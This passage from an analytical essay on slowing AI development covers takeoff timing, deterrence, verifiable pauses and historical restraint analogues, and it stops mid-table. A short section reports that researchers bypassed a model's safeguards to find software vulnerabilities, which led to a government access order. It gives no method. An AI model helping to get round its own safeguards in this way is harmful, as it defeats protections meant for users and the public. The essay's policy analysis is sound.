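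Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. But rivals can't tell from a building's size whether its chips are serving customers or doing research, and a lab could automate its research without adding a building. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its assessment, and its estimate still had a wide range. Hendrycks and his co-authors think spies could learn what they need by hacking phones and workplace messages, which may be true today. But if labs improve their security to prevent theft, they also make it harder for rivals to see what they are building, so a measure that slows copying could undermine deterrence.

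Data centres are vulnerable to attack. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. The effect of sabotage is less certain. Under the equation used for chip restrictions, destroying half of a project's chips at the start of the takeoff period would delay the end of that period by about 4 months, and destroying nine tenths would delay it by about 15, if the owner kept adding chips at the usual rate. The project's best models and methods would also survive wherever it had copies. An attacker would probably have to strike repeatedly. The threat of a single attack might still be enough if the target feared a wider war, but most of the restraint would then come from that fear.

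Agreeing on a red line looks harder still. In nuclear deterrence, each side threatens to respond to a launch, which is obvious. AI research becomes more automated in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so every lab has to guess what its rivals believe. A threat also loses credibility each time a lab goes further and no rival responds. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that mutual deterrence was already the default, but it did not prevent the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic the next year. Rivals could agree on a clearer line, such as a ban on fully automated AI research, and let inspectors check it, but they would then rely on an agreement as well as a threat.

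It is also unclear whether a conflict would stay small. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalation ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and then broader hostilities. They want each side to explain in advance what it would do at each stage, to develop cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles, and to build data centres away from cities. These are sensible precautions, but training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so covert sabotage is easy to disguise and hard to identify. A victim will not be deterred if it blames the sabotage on a software bug, and it may retaliate against an innocent rival if it mistakes a bug for an attack.

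The balance may also be least stable when it matters most. If a government expects its rival's AI to become good enough to defend the rival's data centres, it has a reason to attack before that happens, and the rival has a reason to speed up its work or hide it. This differs from the Cold War, when neither side could expect its next submarine to remove the other's ability to respond.

Deterrence might therefore stop a government from openly building a huge project to dominate the world, but it seems poorly suited to slowing companies that improve their models month by month. Like chip controls, it also works only while dangerous AI needs large data centres full of chips that few firms can make, so both would fail if better methods removed that need.

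## Whether a brake acts in time and keeps holding

A brake that is strong enough and binds enough of the race can still fail if it starts too late or weakens too soon. Delayed neutrons gave Fermi minutes to reinsert his rod. A government that wants to slow AI may have months, and most laws take longer than that to pass and come into force.

### How late is too late

In Gan's 18-month takeoff period, AI takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the capability scale and only about 3 to get through the second half, which holds three quarters of the danger.

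The table uses Gan's equations to illustrate what a law could still achieve, depending on when it started. The last column shows how much longer the takeoff period would last if the law cut research compute to a tenth.

| Month the law starts | Progress already made | Danger already past | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 15 months |
| 6 | 10% | 3% | 13 months |
| 12 | 29% | 11% | 8 months |
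| 15 | 49% | 24% | 5 months |
| 17 | 75% | 52% | 2 months |
| 18 | 100% | 100% | none |

A law that starts in month 15 still comes before most of the danger, but it gains only a third as much time as it would have if it had started at the beginning. After that, each week of delay matters, because the last quarter of the scale takes a single month.

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. If Congress passed the draft on the day the takeoff period began, those measures would start as the period ended. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and the takeoff period began that July, they would start in month 12 of that period, and an official would still have to decide on a limit.

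Writing a bill takes time too. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated intensely for months over the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. They produced a discussion draft but had not yet introduced it in Congress.

Lawmakers can delay a control measure even after its start date is written into law. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties cover uses such as hiring, so they wouldn't have slowed frontier development even on the original schedule. But the earlier new date is 40 months after the Act entered into force, more than twice the length of the takeoff period in Gan's scenario.

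Nobody knows how much time a brake would have to act. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model whose median takeoff lengths range from 9 to 18 months. They also give a one in ten chance of a longer takeoff, lasting more than 3.6 years in the shortest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the longest. An 18-month delay would make a brake useless in a takeoff of median length, but would matter little in a slow one.

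### An order that took effect the same day

The US government can act much faster under powers it already has. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer.

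The Commerce Department had sent the order as an export control, which stretched existing law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, so a court might have struck the order down if it had lasted.

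The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

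The order stopped access to two models. It set no limit on training or research, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. It may have slowed development a little, since foreign researchers at the company could not use its best models for two weeks. Mayer Brown notes that on a broad reading, companies might need licences for foreign employees who develop AI infrastructure. If the government enforced that reading at every American lab, it would have a very fast brake on development, though some of those employees would probably leave to work for competitors abroad.

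Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the order as "arbitrary" and "post-hoc" because the government acted only after the release and without a published standard. Anthropic made a similar complaint but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By early August the government had reportedly finished a framework for frontier models, which it declined to publish. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

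Within two months the executive branch had built a rough licensing system, while Congress was still discussing drafts. An emergency order could cover the months before a law takes effect, but officials can drop it as quickly as they impose it, so it would be a poor way to restrain a race for years.

### How a pause weakens

Suppose a brake starts in time, and the United States and China both stop capability research. The gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's model both countries keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country can advance if it secretly resumes research. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed on the first day of the pause would need only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two.

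Inspections that are fast enough at first therefore become too slow. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would catch it in time if it began on the first day of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before they reported it.

Gan uses a simple game to work out how long such an agreement can last. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, and it gets half of that control if both countries make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

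- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- If one cheats and the other never responds, the cheat gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Each country gets a payoff of 1.0 from a race and 2.5 from a joint pause, but it would get 3.2 by cheating on the pause without being discovered in time. If inspectors do discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its research and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly the 2.5 that the country would get by keeping to the pause.

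That requirement is fairly easy to meet at first. With 12 months to work in, inspectors can meet it even if they would need 31 months on average to find a secret project. As the follower's catch-up time falls, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average time to discovery needed (months) | Each country's payoff after paying for inspection |
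|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

A country that leaves the agreement gets 1.0 from racing. Staying is worth slightly more than that in month 18, the same in month 18.9, and less by month 24. If inspection costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which the pause will end before a cheat could catch up. If inspection costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Cooperation also ends sooner, in month 10.9, if a country needs two months to restart its research after discovering a cheat.

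The inspections only make cheating unattractive. A country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. Inspectors would have to work about six times as fast to reduce that to 10 percent, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will race despite having signed the agreement.

The result also depends on how much the follower had been copying the leader. The 18.9-month figure applies if 81 percent of the follower's progress came from the leader. At 61 percent, cooperation lasts only until month 8, and at 41 percent only until month 2.5. If the follower had kept pace entirely through its own research, the agreement could not start without cheaper inspection.

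Greater fear of AI doesn't necessarily help. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 40 percent in the game. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race, and a follower that knew this could cheat freely. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

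Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The game also assumes that a country loses something important the moment its rival overtakes it, which may not be true. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still finish the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. The shrinking window matters if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps as a military advantage.

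It is more certain that the follower's catch-up time would shrink during the pause, since this requires only a growing stock of chips that a cheating country can use. The same equations imply that if neither country added compute during the pause, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up no matter when it started. A pause that covered chips as well as research would not weaken in this way.

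### Plan A's five years

*AI 2040* sets out Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence. Under the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance under joint supervision, pause its development in 2035 when it is about as capable as the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

Five years is a long time for the kind of pause Gan models. Extending the calculation gives a catch-up time for the follower of about 3.5 months after three years, 2 after four and 1 after five. The agreement would last only if inspection cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes and each country responded to a discovery immediately.

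Plan A tries to avoid this problem by keeping the new chips away from any secret project. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The technology to monitor the data centres doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to develop, so someone would have to start on it well before the agreement.

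A cheat would then have only the hidden 1.5 percent. Suppose a secret project had 1.5 percent of the compute of a full-speed project and used all of it for research. Under Gan's equations, it would take about 15 years to get through the takeoff period, which fits the plan's own estimate of more than a decade. But if the secret project's chips doubled every six months, as everyone else's do in the model, it would take only about three and a half years. Inspectors should therefore put tracking new chips ahead of finding the last of the old ones.

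These estimates are shaky. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that team members' intuitions differed. The pause would also come at the end of Gan's takeoff period, when each chip produces ten times as much research as at the beginning, so a secret project with a copy of the paused models could do much more with its 1.5 percent.

Alexander doesn't expect the agreement to last indefinitely. He points out that arms control treaties tend to collapse, and that better chips and algorithms may eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. Inspectors couldn't find every machine of that size. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

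Better algorithms are harder to control than chips, which inspectors can count. Plan A would make AI research public so that neither country could gain a secret lead. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might then publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict publication instead. Another replied that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other noticing. Both objections seem right. A treaty could try to prevent anyone from finding such a method. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would limit dangerous research as well as the scale of training, but concedes that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

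The pause may also need to last longer than the agreement can survive. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, explains that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers still can't align AI. This is a sensible safety rule, but each extra year gives a hidden project more time and the treaty more chances to collapse. Kokotajlo is not confident that anyone will try Plan A, and in the same interview he put the chance of something like it at 5 to 20 percent (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

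### When the pause ends

Chips that pile up during a pause make progress faster once the pause ends. In Gan's model, a takeoff that would otherwise take 18 months takes 3.6 months if it starts after a three-year pause. The other rows of the table apply the same equation to pauses of different lengths.

| Length of pause | Takeoff period afterwards | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | none |
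| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of the takeoff period by only five months, because the extra chips make up the other seven. Longer pauses keep more of their delay, but progress jumps much more sharply when they end. New methods discovered during the pause would make that jump even bigger.

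The jump doesn't raise the risk in Gan's model. The danger of training new AI models depends on how far capability rises, not how fast, and a shorter takeoff means fewer months of operating dangerous AI models. But Gan's model leaves out the people who have to notice a problem and decide how to respond. They would have 18 months to do so without a pause, and about one month after a five-year pause.

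Governments could prevent the jump by lifting the brake gradually. To make the takeoff period last 18 months after a three-year pause, they would have to hold research to about 0.8 percent of compute, instead of the 50 percent that racing labs use. Plan A has a similar safeguard, a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together and by the same amount. A sudden collapse of the agreement is more dangerous because nobody would enforce a ceiling. Kokotajlo has discussed destroying the compute built since the deal if that happens, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country would have to do this when it trusted the other least.

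A pause is worthwhile because of the safety research done during it. In Gan's model, two years of research cut the danger at every later level of capability to about 13 percent of what it would otherwise be, and three years cut it to 4.5 percent. If the research were half as productive, three years would cut the danger only to 21 percent. The whole case for a pause depends on how productive the research is, which nobody has measured.

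Under Gan's productivity assumption, and if the danger ends when the first country finishes, extending a joint pause from two years to three lowers the risk of catastrophe from 7 percent to 2.3 percent. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, which helps if agreements don't last. Grace (2022) complains in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people often treat a temporary delay as worthless, and these figures support her.

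Safety research can also help the agreement last. If the treaty requires the follower to do as much of it as the leader, and inspectors verify this, the pause becomes safer and each country has more to lose by ending it. In the game, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

The right time to begin a pause is less clear. Grace lists an argument that safety work is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, so developers should get as close to that point as they can and then stop. In Gan's baseline, safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, so it can't test this argument. The argument has some force, since researchers learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones. But at full speed the last quarter of the capability scale takes one month, so a government that planned to stop three quarters of the way up and acted a month late would be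 too late to stop anything. Plan A addresses this by slowing development first, so that both countries are already moving at a supervised pace when they reach the planned stopping point.

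## What reactors and earlier technologies show about relying on one brake

Any one of the cadmium strips in Fermi's pile could stop the reaction, but on the day of the experiment his team had four ways to stop it, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. Weil, who was withdrawing one rod by hand, could push it back in. An automatic rod would insert itself if the reaction passed a preset level. If Weil collapsed or the automatic rod failed, the physicist Norman Hilberry would cut a rope with an axe to release an emergency rod. A squad stood on a platform, ready to flood the pile with a cadmium-salt solution. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* explains that the team did not want to rely completely on mechanical rods. The solution could still have entered the pile if a warped channel had jammed a rod.

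The automatic rod slammed into the pile that morning because someone had set its trip level too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. Few brakes on AI would cause so little disruption if triggered by mistake. A company that halted a training run over a false alarm might lose weeks, and a government that called a national pause over one might never get support for another.

### When one rod was enough

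Eighteen years later, a reactor in Idaho showed the danger of a single powerful rod. The US Army built the reactor, called SL-1, as a prototype for a nuclear plant small enough to be flown to Arctic radar stations. Tardiff (1962), in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents*, explains that the design allowed for nine control rods, but a smaller core with five met the requirements. This made the central rod unusually powerful. Withdrawing it was enough to start a chain reaction, even with the other four fully inserted.

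On 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting the rods to their motors, which meant lifting each rod about three inches by hand. The reactor had last been measured to become critical with the central rod about 14 inches out. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024) reports that investigators used scratch marks on the rod and its guide tube to work out that the rod had come out 26¼ inches. The reactor became critical on prompt neutrons alone, so the delayed neutrons that had made Fermi's pile manageable gave no protection. Within four milliseconds the heat flashed water to steam. The reactor vessel jumped nine feet, and all three men died.

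Nobody knows why the rod came out so far. Tardiff counts 33 cases of rods sticking or moving sluggishly in the last two months, few of which anyone formally reported. Nothing physically stopped an operator from lifting a rod too high, and the written procedure didn't mention the danger. But when investigators asked other operators whether they had realised that removing the central rod would make the reactor critical, they answered "Of course!" They had often talked about pulling it out if the Russians came.

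If a single control rod can stop a reactor, withdrawing that rod can also start it. Repealing a single strong AI rule could likewise cause a surge of progress.

After the SL-1 accident, the Atomic Energy Commission checked the shutdown procedures of the country's 47 licensed reactors, and instructions that had filled two pages grew into thick books, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The main design lesson, according to What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster*, is that withdrawing a single rod should not be enough to make a shut-down reactor critical.

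### Assuming that the best rod fails

American rules now assume that the strongest control rod fails to insert. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) definition *Shutdown margin* describes the margin as how far below critical a reactor would be with every rod inserted except the strongest, which is fully out. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operation* handbook calls this the stuck rod criterion and gives a typical margin of 1 to 5 percent, which means the remaining rods must bring the multiplication factor, *k*, down to between about 0.99 and 0.95. At one plant, NRC limits give operators 12 hours to shut down if the core no longer meets the rule.

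A reactor also needs a way to control the reaction without rods. NRC reviewers check that each design has two independent control systems. According to NRC documents, one recent design uses rods and boron dissolved in the cooling water. Fermi similarly combined cadmium rods with a cadmium solution.

It is difficult to make two systems independent. Under the US design criteria, which CustomsMobile reproduces, designers should consider whether duplicate parts could fail together for a systematic reason. This happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. Either of two circuit breakers should have dropped the control rods automatically, but both had been poorly maintained and neither opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. A rule that CustomsMobile also reproduces now requires pressurised-water reactors to have some emergency equipment of a different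 kind from the normal shutdown system.

The Chernobyl reactor had 211 control rods, but most of them shared a design flaw. Each had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to enter the core, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped up. On 26 April 1986 the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. When they pressed the emergency button, the rods went in together and added to a power surge that destroyed the reactor within seconds. Engineers had noticed the effect at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

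A brake on AI could also speed up the race at first if companies knew it was coming. A law due to take effect in 18 months would give every company a reason to begin its largest training run before then, much as export controls led Chinese firms to stockpile chips.

Reactor engineers can test a control rod before they rely on it, and uranium can't adapt to get around it. Earlier attempts to restrain a technology are a better guide to brakes that people may resist.

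### Scientists who restrained themselves

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and its explosive potential, in 1933, but he didn't know which element could sustain one. The discovery of fission pointed to uranium, and in early 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their results on the neutrons that fission releases. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring. That one refusal ended the effort, because Szilard and Enrico Fermi then had little reason to keep their own results secret and published them too.

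A second attempt in 1940 worked better, partly because physicists could keep a discovery secret without losing credit for it. Under the arrangement Grace describes, a journal could verify a result and record who found it first, but withhold the details until later. American researchers withheld their finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a worse result and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain.

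But the silence was itself a clue to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained many of the details. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that a 2015 study by Grace found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a very secretive leader. The leader would then have little time for safety work, so Ord rejects leaving that work until just before AI becomes powerful.

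Biologists had more success in 1974. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered microbes could cause cancer in people. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how leading researchers called for a voluntary worldwide halt to certain experiments. University and industry laboratories all observed the halt. In February 1975, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research could continue under specific restrictions.

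The halt lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. The people who asked for it would have to stop their own work, and they agreed that the risk was real. A laboratory that obeyed would not fall far behind, because its competitors had stopped too. Such conditions are rare. After biologists called for a halt to editing inheritable human DNA, a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and did not stop it. China sent him to prison for three years, which may have deterred others but couldn't undo what he had done.

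Vermeer thinks a pause in AI research is unlikely to succeed without the kind of agreement about the risks that biologists had in 1974, and points out that many people who signed the 2023 call for a pause ignored it. AI executives now agree more about the danger, but they have more to lose commercially than those biologists did.

### Countries that acted alone

The Asilomar agreement did not cover Soviet military research. By then, the Soviet government was building a secret organisation, Biopreparat, which would use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

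President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for any other country. This was fairly easy because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. His decision helped produce a 1972 treaty that banned the weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

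The American example may have strengthened a norm that most countries still respect, but it didn't restrain America's main rival, the Soviet Union. Some Soviet officials believed the Americans were continuing in secret too. Rivals might also doubt that a country had stopped developing AI unless they could inspect its laboratories.

The United States also tried to slow the spread of encryption. After academics invented a practical new form of it in the 1970s, the National Security Agency worried that foreigners would use it to hide from American spies. Vermeer reports that the agency first tried to obstruct the research, then negotiated limits with the academics. For about two decades, the government treated encryption products as munitions and barred companies from exporting strong ones unless it could obtain a key.

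As banks and online shops came to need strong encryption, support for the export controls on it collapsed. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and court cases and new legislation made the controls harder to enforce. The government dismantled most of the controls within a few years. They had probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but anyone determined to get it could. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Engineers also built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, which left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2015 and 2023.

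Vermeer advises caution about any AI control that depends mainly on stopping the spread of software or model weights. Export controls on chips avoid this problem because chips are physical. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 did not avoid it, although the order was easy to enforce while the model existed only on computers that Anthropic controlled. The encryption controls lasted much longer than an 18-month takeoff period. They could reasonably count as a success if the goal was to slow most users for a year or two, but not if it was to stop the most determined rival.

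American regulation slowed nuclear power mainly in the United States. Licensing became slower and more expensive during the 1970s, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Regulation was only one cause of the slowdown. Electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made construction expensive. France started a huge building programme in 1974 and eventually got most of its electricity from reactors. Japan and South Korea also kept building, and China later built dozens of reactors.

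Restraint did the United States some harm. When companies started building reactors again, the two in Georgia were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the industry had lost experience. But French reactors did not make American ones worthless, and the United States still has more reactors than any other country. Falling behind in AI could be much more serious if the winner takes most of the profits or gains a military advantage.

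### How the Montreal Protocol made restraint spread

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and they destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the late 1970s, the United States and a few other countries banned most spray cans that used them. These bans gained some time but did not solve the problem, because world production fell for several years and then rose again as other uses grew.

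The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited eight chemicals. It would take effect only once at least 11 parties accounting for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals had ratified it, so no country had to comply until the countries that consumed most of them were also bound.

The Montreal Protocol's trade clauses gave the remaining countries a reason to join. Members had to stop buying ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. Suppose a country gains 1 by staying outside and would lose 2 if the whole world refused to trade with it. If the loss is proportional to the members' share of the market, joining becomes worthwhile once that share exceeds one half. Each country that joins increases the others' loss from staying out, so restraint spreads through a feedback loop like those that drive a race.

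Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. By contrast, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, while it was the only country with the bomb. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because the plan looked like a way to preserve American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. A freeze on AI capabilities could easily look the same way to China.

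Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. There was some cheating, however. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for about five years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Detecting the cheating after five years was soon enough to protect the ozone layer, which changes slowly, but would be far too late in an AI race.

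The treaty had another advantage that a limit on AI may lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that stopped companies from developing more capable models but let them keep selling the ones they had. They would keep their revenue but lose the chance to pull ahead.

A trade clause for AI might deny chips, cloud computing and customers to any developer that rejected a common limit. Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could make rejecting it costly. But members of the Montreal Protocol accepted the limits themselves, whereas the United States has restricted China's access to chips without slowing its own companies. China would gain little by accepting a common limit if those restrictions continued anyway.

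### What the six cases have in common

| Case | Actors | Coverage | Gain from defecting | Ease of detection | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | A few dozen physicists | Partial in 1939, wider in 1940 | High | Easy for papers, hard for spying | Weeks, then until wartime secrecy | Failed, then delayed some rivals |
| Recombinant DNA pause | One small research field | Almost complete | Low for a short pause | Fairly easy | About 7 months | Held |
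| Biological weapons | Two superpowers and others | US alone, then a treaty | High in Soviet eyes | Very hard | Since 1969 | US stopped, Soviet Union expanded |
| Encryption exports | Any software developer | American exports | High | Easy for sales, hard for copying | About 20 years | Slowed the spread, then lapsed |
| US nuclear power | About 30 countries | US only | High where fuel was scarce | Very easy | Decades | US nearly stopped, others built |
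| Montreal Protocol | A small group of producers, then all countries | Two thirds of consumption, then everyone | Low after trade clauses | Moderate | Since 1989 | Mostly held |

The pause on DNA experiments and the Montreal Protocol are the two clearest successes. Both covered almost everyone who could have continued the restricted activity, which fits the earlier finding that a brake works only if the part of the race it doesn't cover cannot sustain itself. Both also left little to gain from cheating, because the biologists kept their pause short and the Montreal negotiators changed the incentives.

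Detection alone seems to matter less. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station, but France had never promised not to build any. Evidence of cheating is useful only if someone has agreed to a limit and others are willing to respond when they break it. The lack of inspection mattered a great deal in the Soviet biological weapons programme because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty and could violate it secretly.

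Having only a few actors isn't enough to ensure restraint either. The arms race had only two superpowers, and a few dozen physicists could not agree in 1939. One well-placed dissenter can do more harm than many minor ones if everyone else is waiting to see what that dissenter does.

These comparisons rest on only six cases, which are not a random sample. Vermeer examined technologies that influential people already wanted to use as models for AI. Grace's longer list of valuable technologies that people slowed down includes only cases where restraint had some effect. The examples are still evidence against the claim that restraint never works. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone has tried to clone a human, even without an explicit agreement between countries.

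Undiscovered cheating also makes controls look more effective than they were. If nobody had defected from Biopreparat, the biological weapons treaty might look like a triumph. Some successes are probably missed too, because a technology that people abandon early may leave so little trace that nobody counts it.

None of the six technologies improved itself the way AI might. A better refrigerant, for example, did not help chemists invent the next one. Fission research in 1939 probably came closest, because each published result quickly prompted more experiments. The first attempt to restrain that research failed within weeks.

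### Starting with one rule

Despite this record, there is a good argument for starting with a single rule. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) collected fifty older ways of checking or stopping a decision, including the referee, the veto and the flight recorder. They concluded that almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They think the AI debate stalls because people try to settle too many details before doing anything.

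Under one proposal, a laboratory could start on its own by publishing the names of the people who can stop a model's training or release, how long each model took to build, and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Later, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to stop some work, and a law would make the arrangement last.

Rosenbacke and colleagues give thin evidence about the fifty mechanisms. Their list mostly explains what each one does and which part of their argument it illustrates, not how it began. At least one entry, the missile inspections of 1987, needed both the United States and the Soviet Union from the start. They call the examples "purely illustrative" and say they are not evidence that the mechanisms would work for AI.

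Most of the mechanisms also check decisions without requiring anyone to fall behind a rival. A hospital that introduces second opinions doesn't lose its patients to one that refuses to, but an AI company that limits its own speed may lose its lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this difference. Their first step doesn't require any laboratory to slow down, and they want limits on training and release to take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, similar to the threshold in the Montreal Protocol. Their argument therefore supports one company starting to make itself accountable, but it gives little reason to think one company can restrain the race.

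A single rule has practical advantages. The first Montreal limits covered eight chemicals, so a customs officer could learn what to look for. It was also clear what the biologists had stopped doing in 1974. Supporters can demand a simple rule in definite terms, and violators have a harder time claiming they were confused by it. Many overlapping rules cost more to enforce, and companies can exploit the gaps between them.

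The same simplicity helps opponents, who have only one measure to defeat. A government under pressure can withdraw a rule quickly, as the 18-day order against Anthropic's models shows. If no other measure is in force, the race then resumes at full speed.

### When several measures help

Several measures can protect against the failure of one only if the others are strong enough. In the earlier example of two blocs, bloc A had to cut its responses by 41 percent to hold the race. If each measure cuts them by 25 percent and the effects multiply, two measures achieve 44 percent, which is enough, but the race accelerates if either fails. Three achieve 58 percent, and any one of them can fail without letting the race accelerate. Two weak brakes are therefore no safer than one strong brake if both have to work. The stuck rod criterion suggests a better test, which is whether a policy would still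 hold the race without its strongest measure.

Shared causes of failure make this harder to achieve. Suppose any one of several measures could restrain the race alone, but each has a 50 percent chance of failing. The table compares independent failures with a case where half of each measure's chance of failure comes from a single event that would disable them all.

| Number of measures | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with a shared cause |
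|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 28% |

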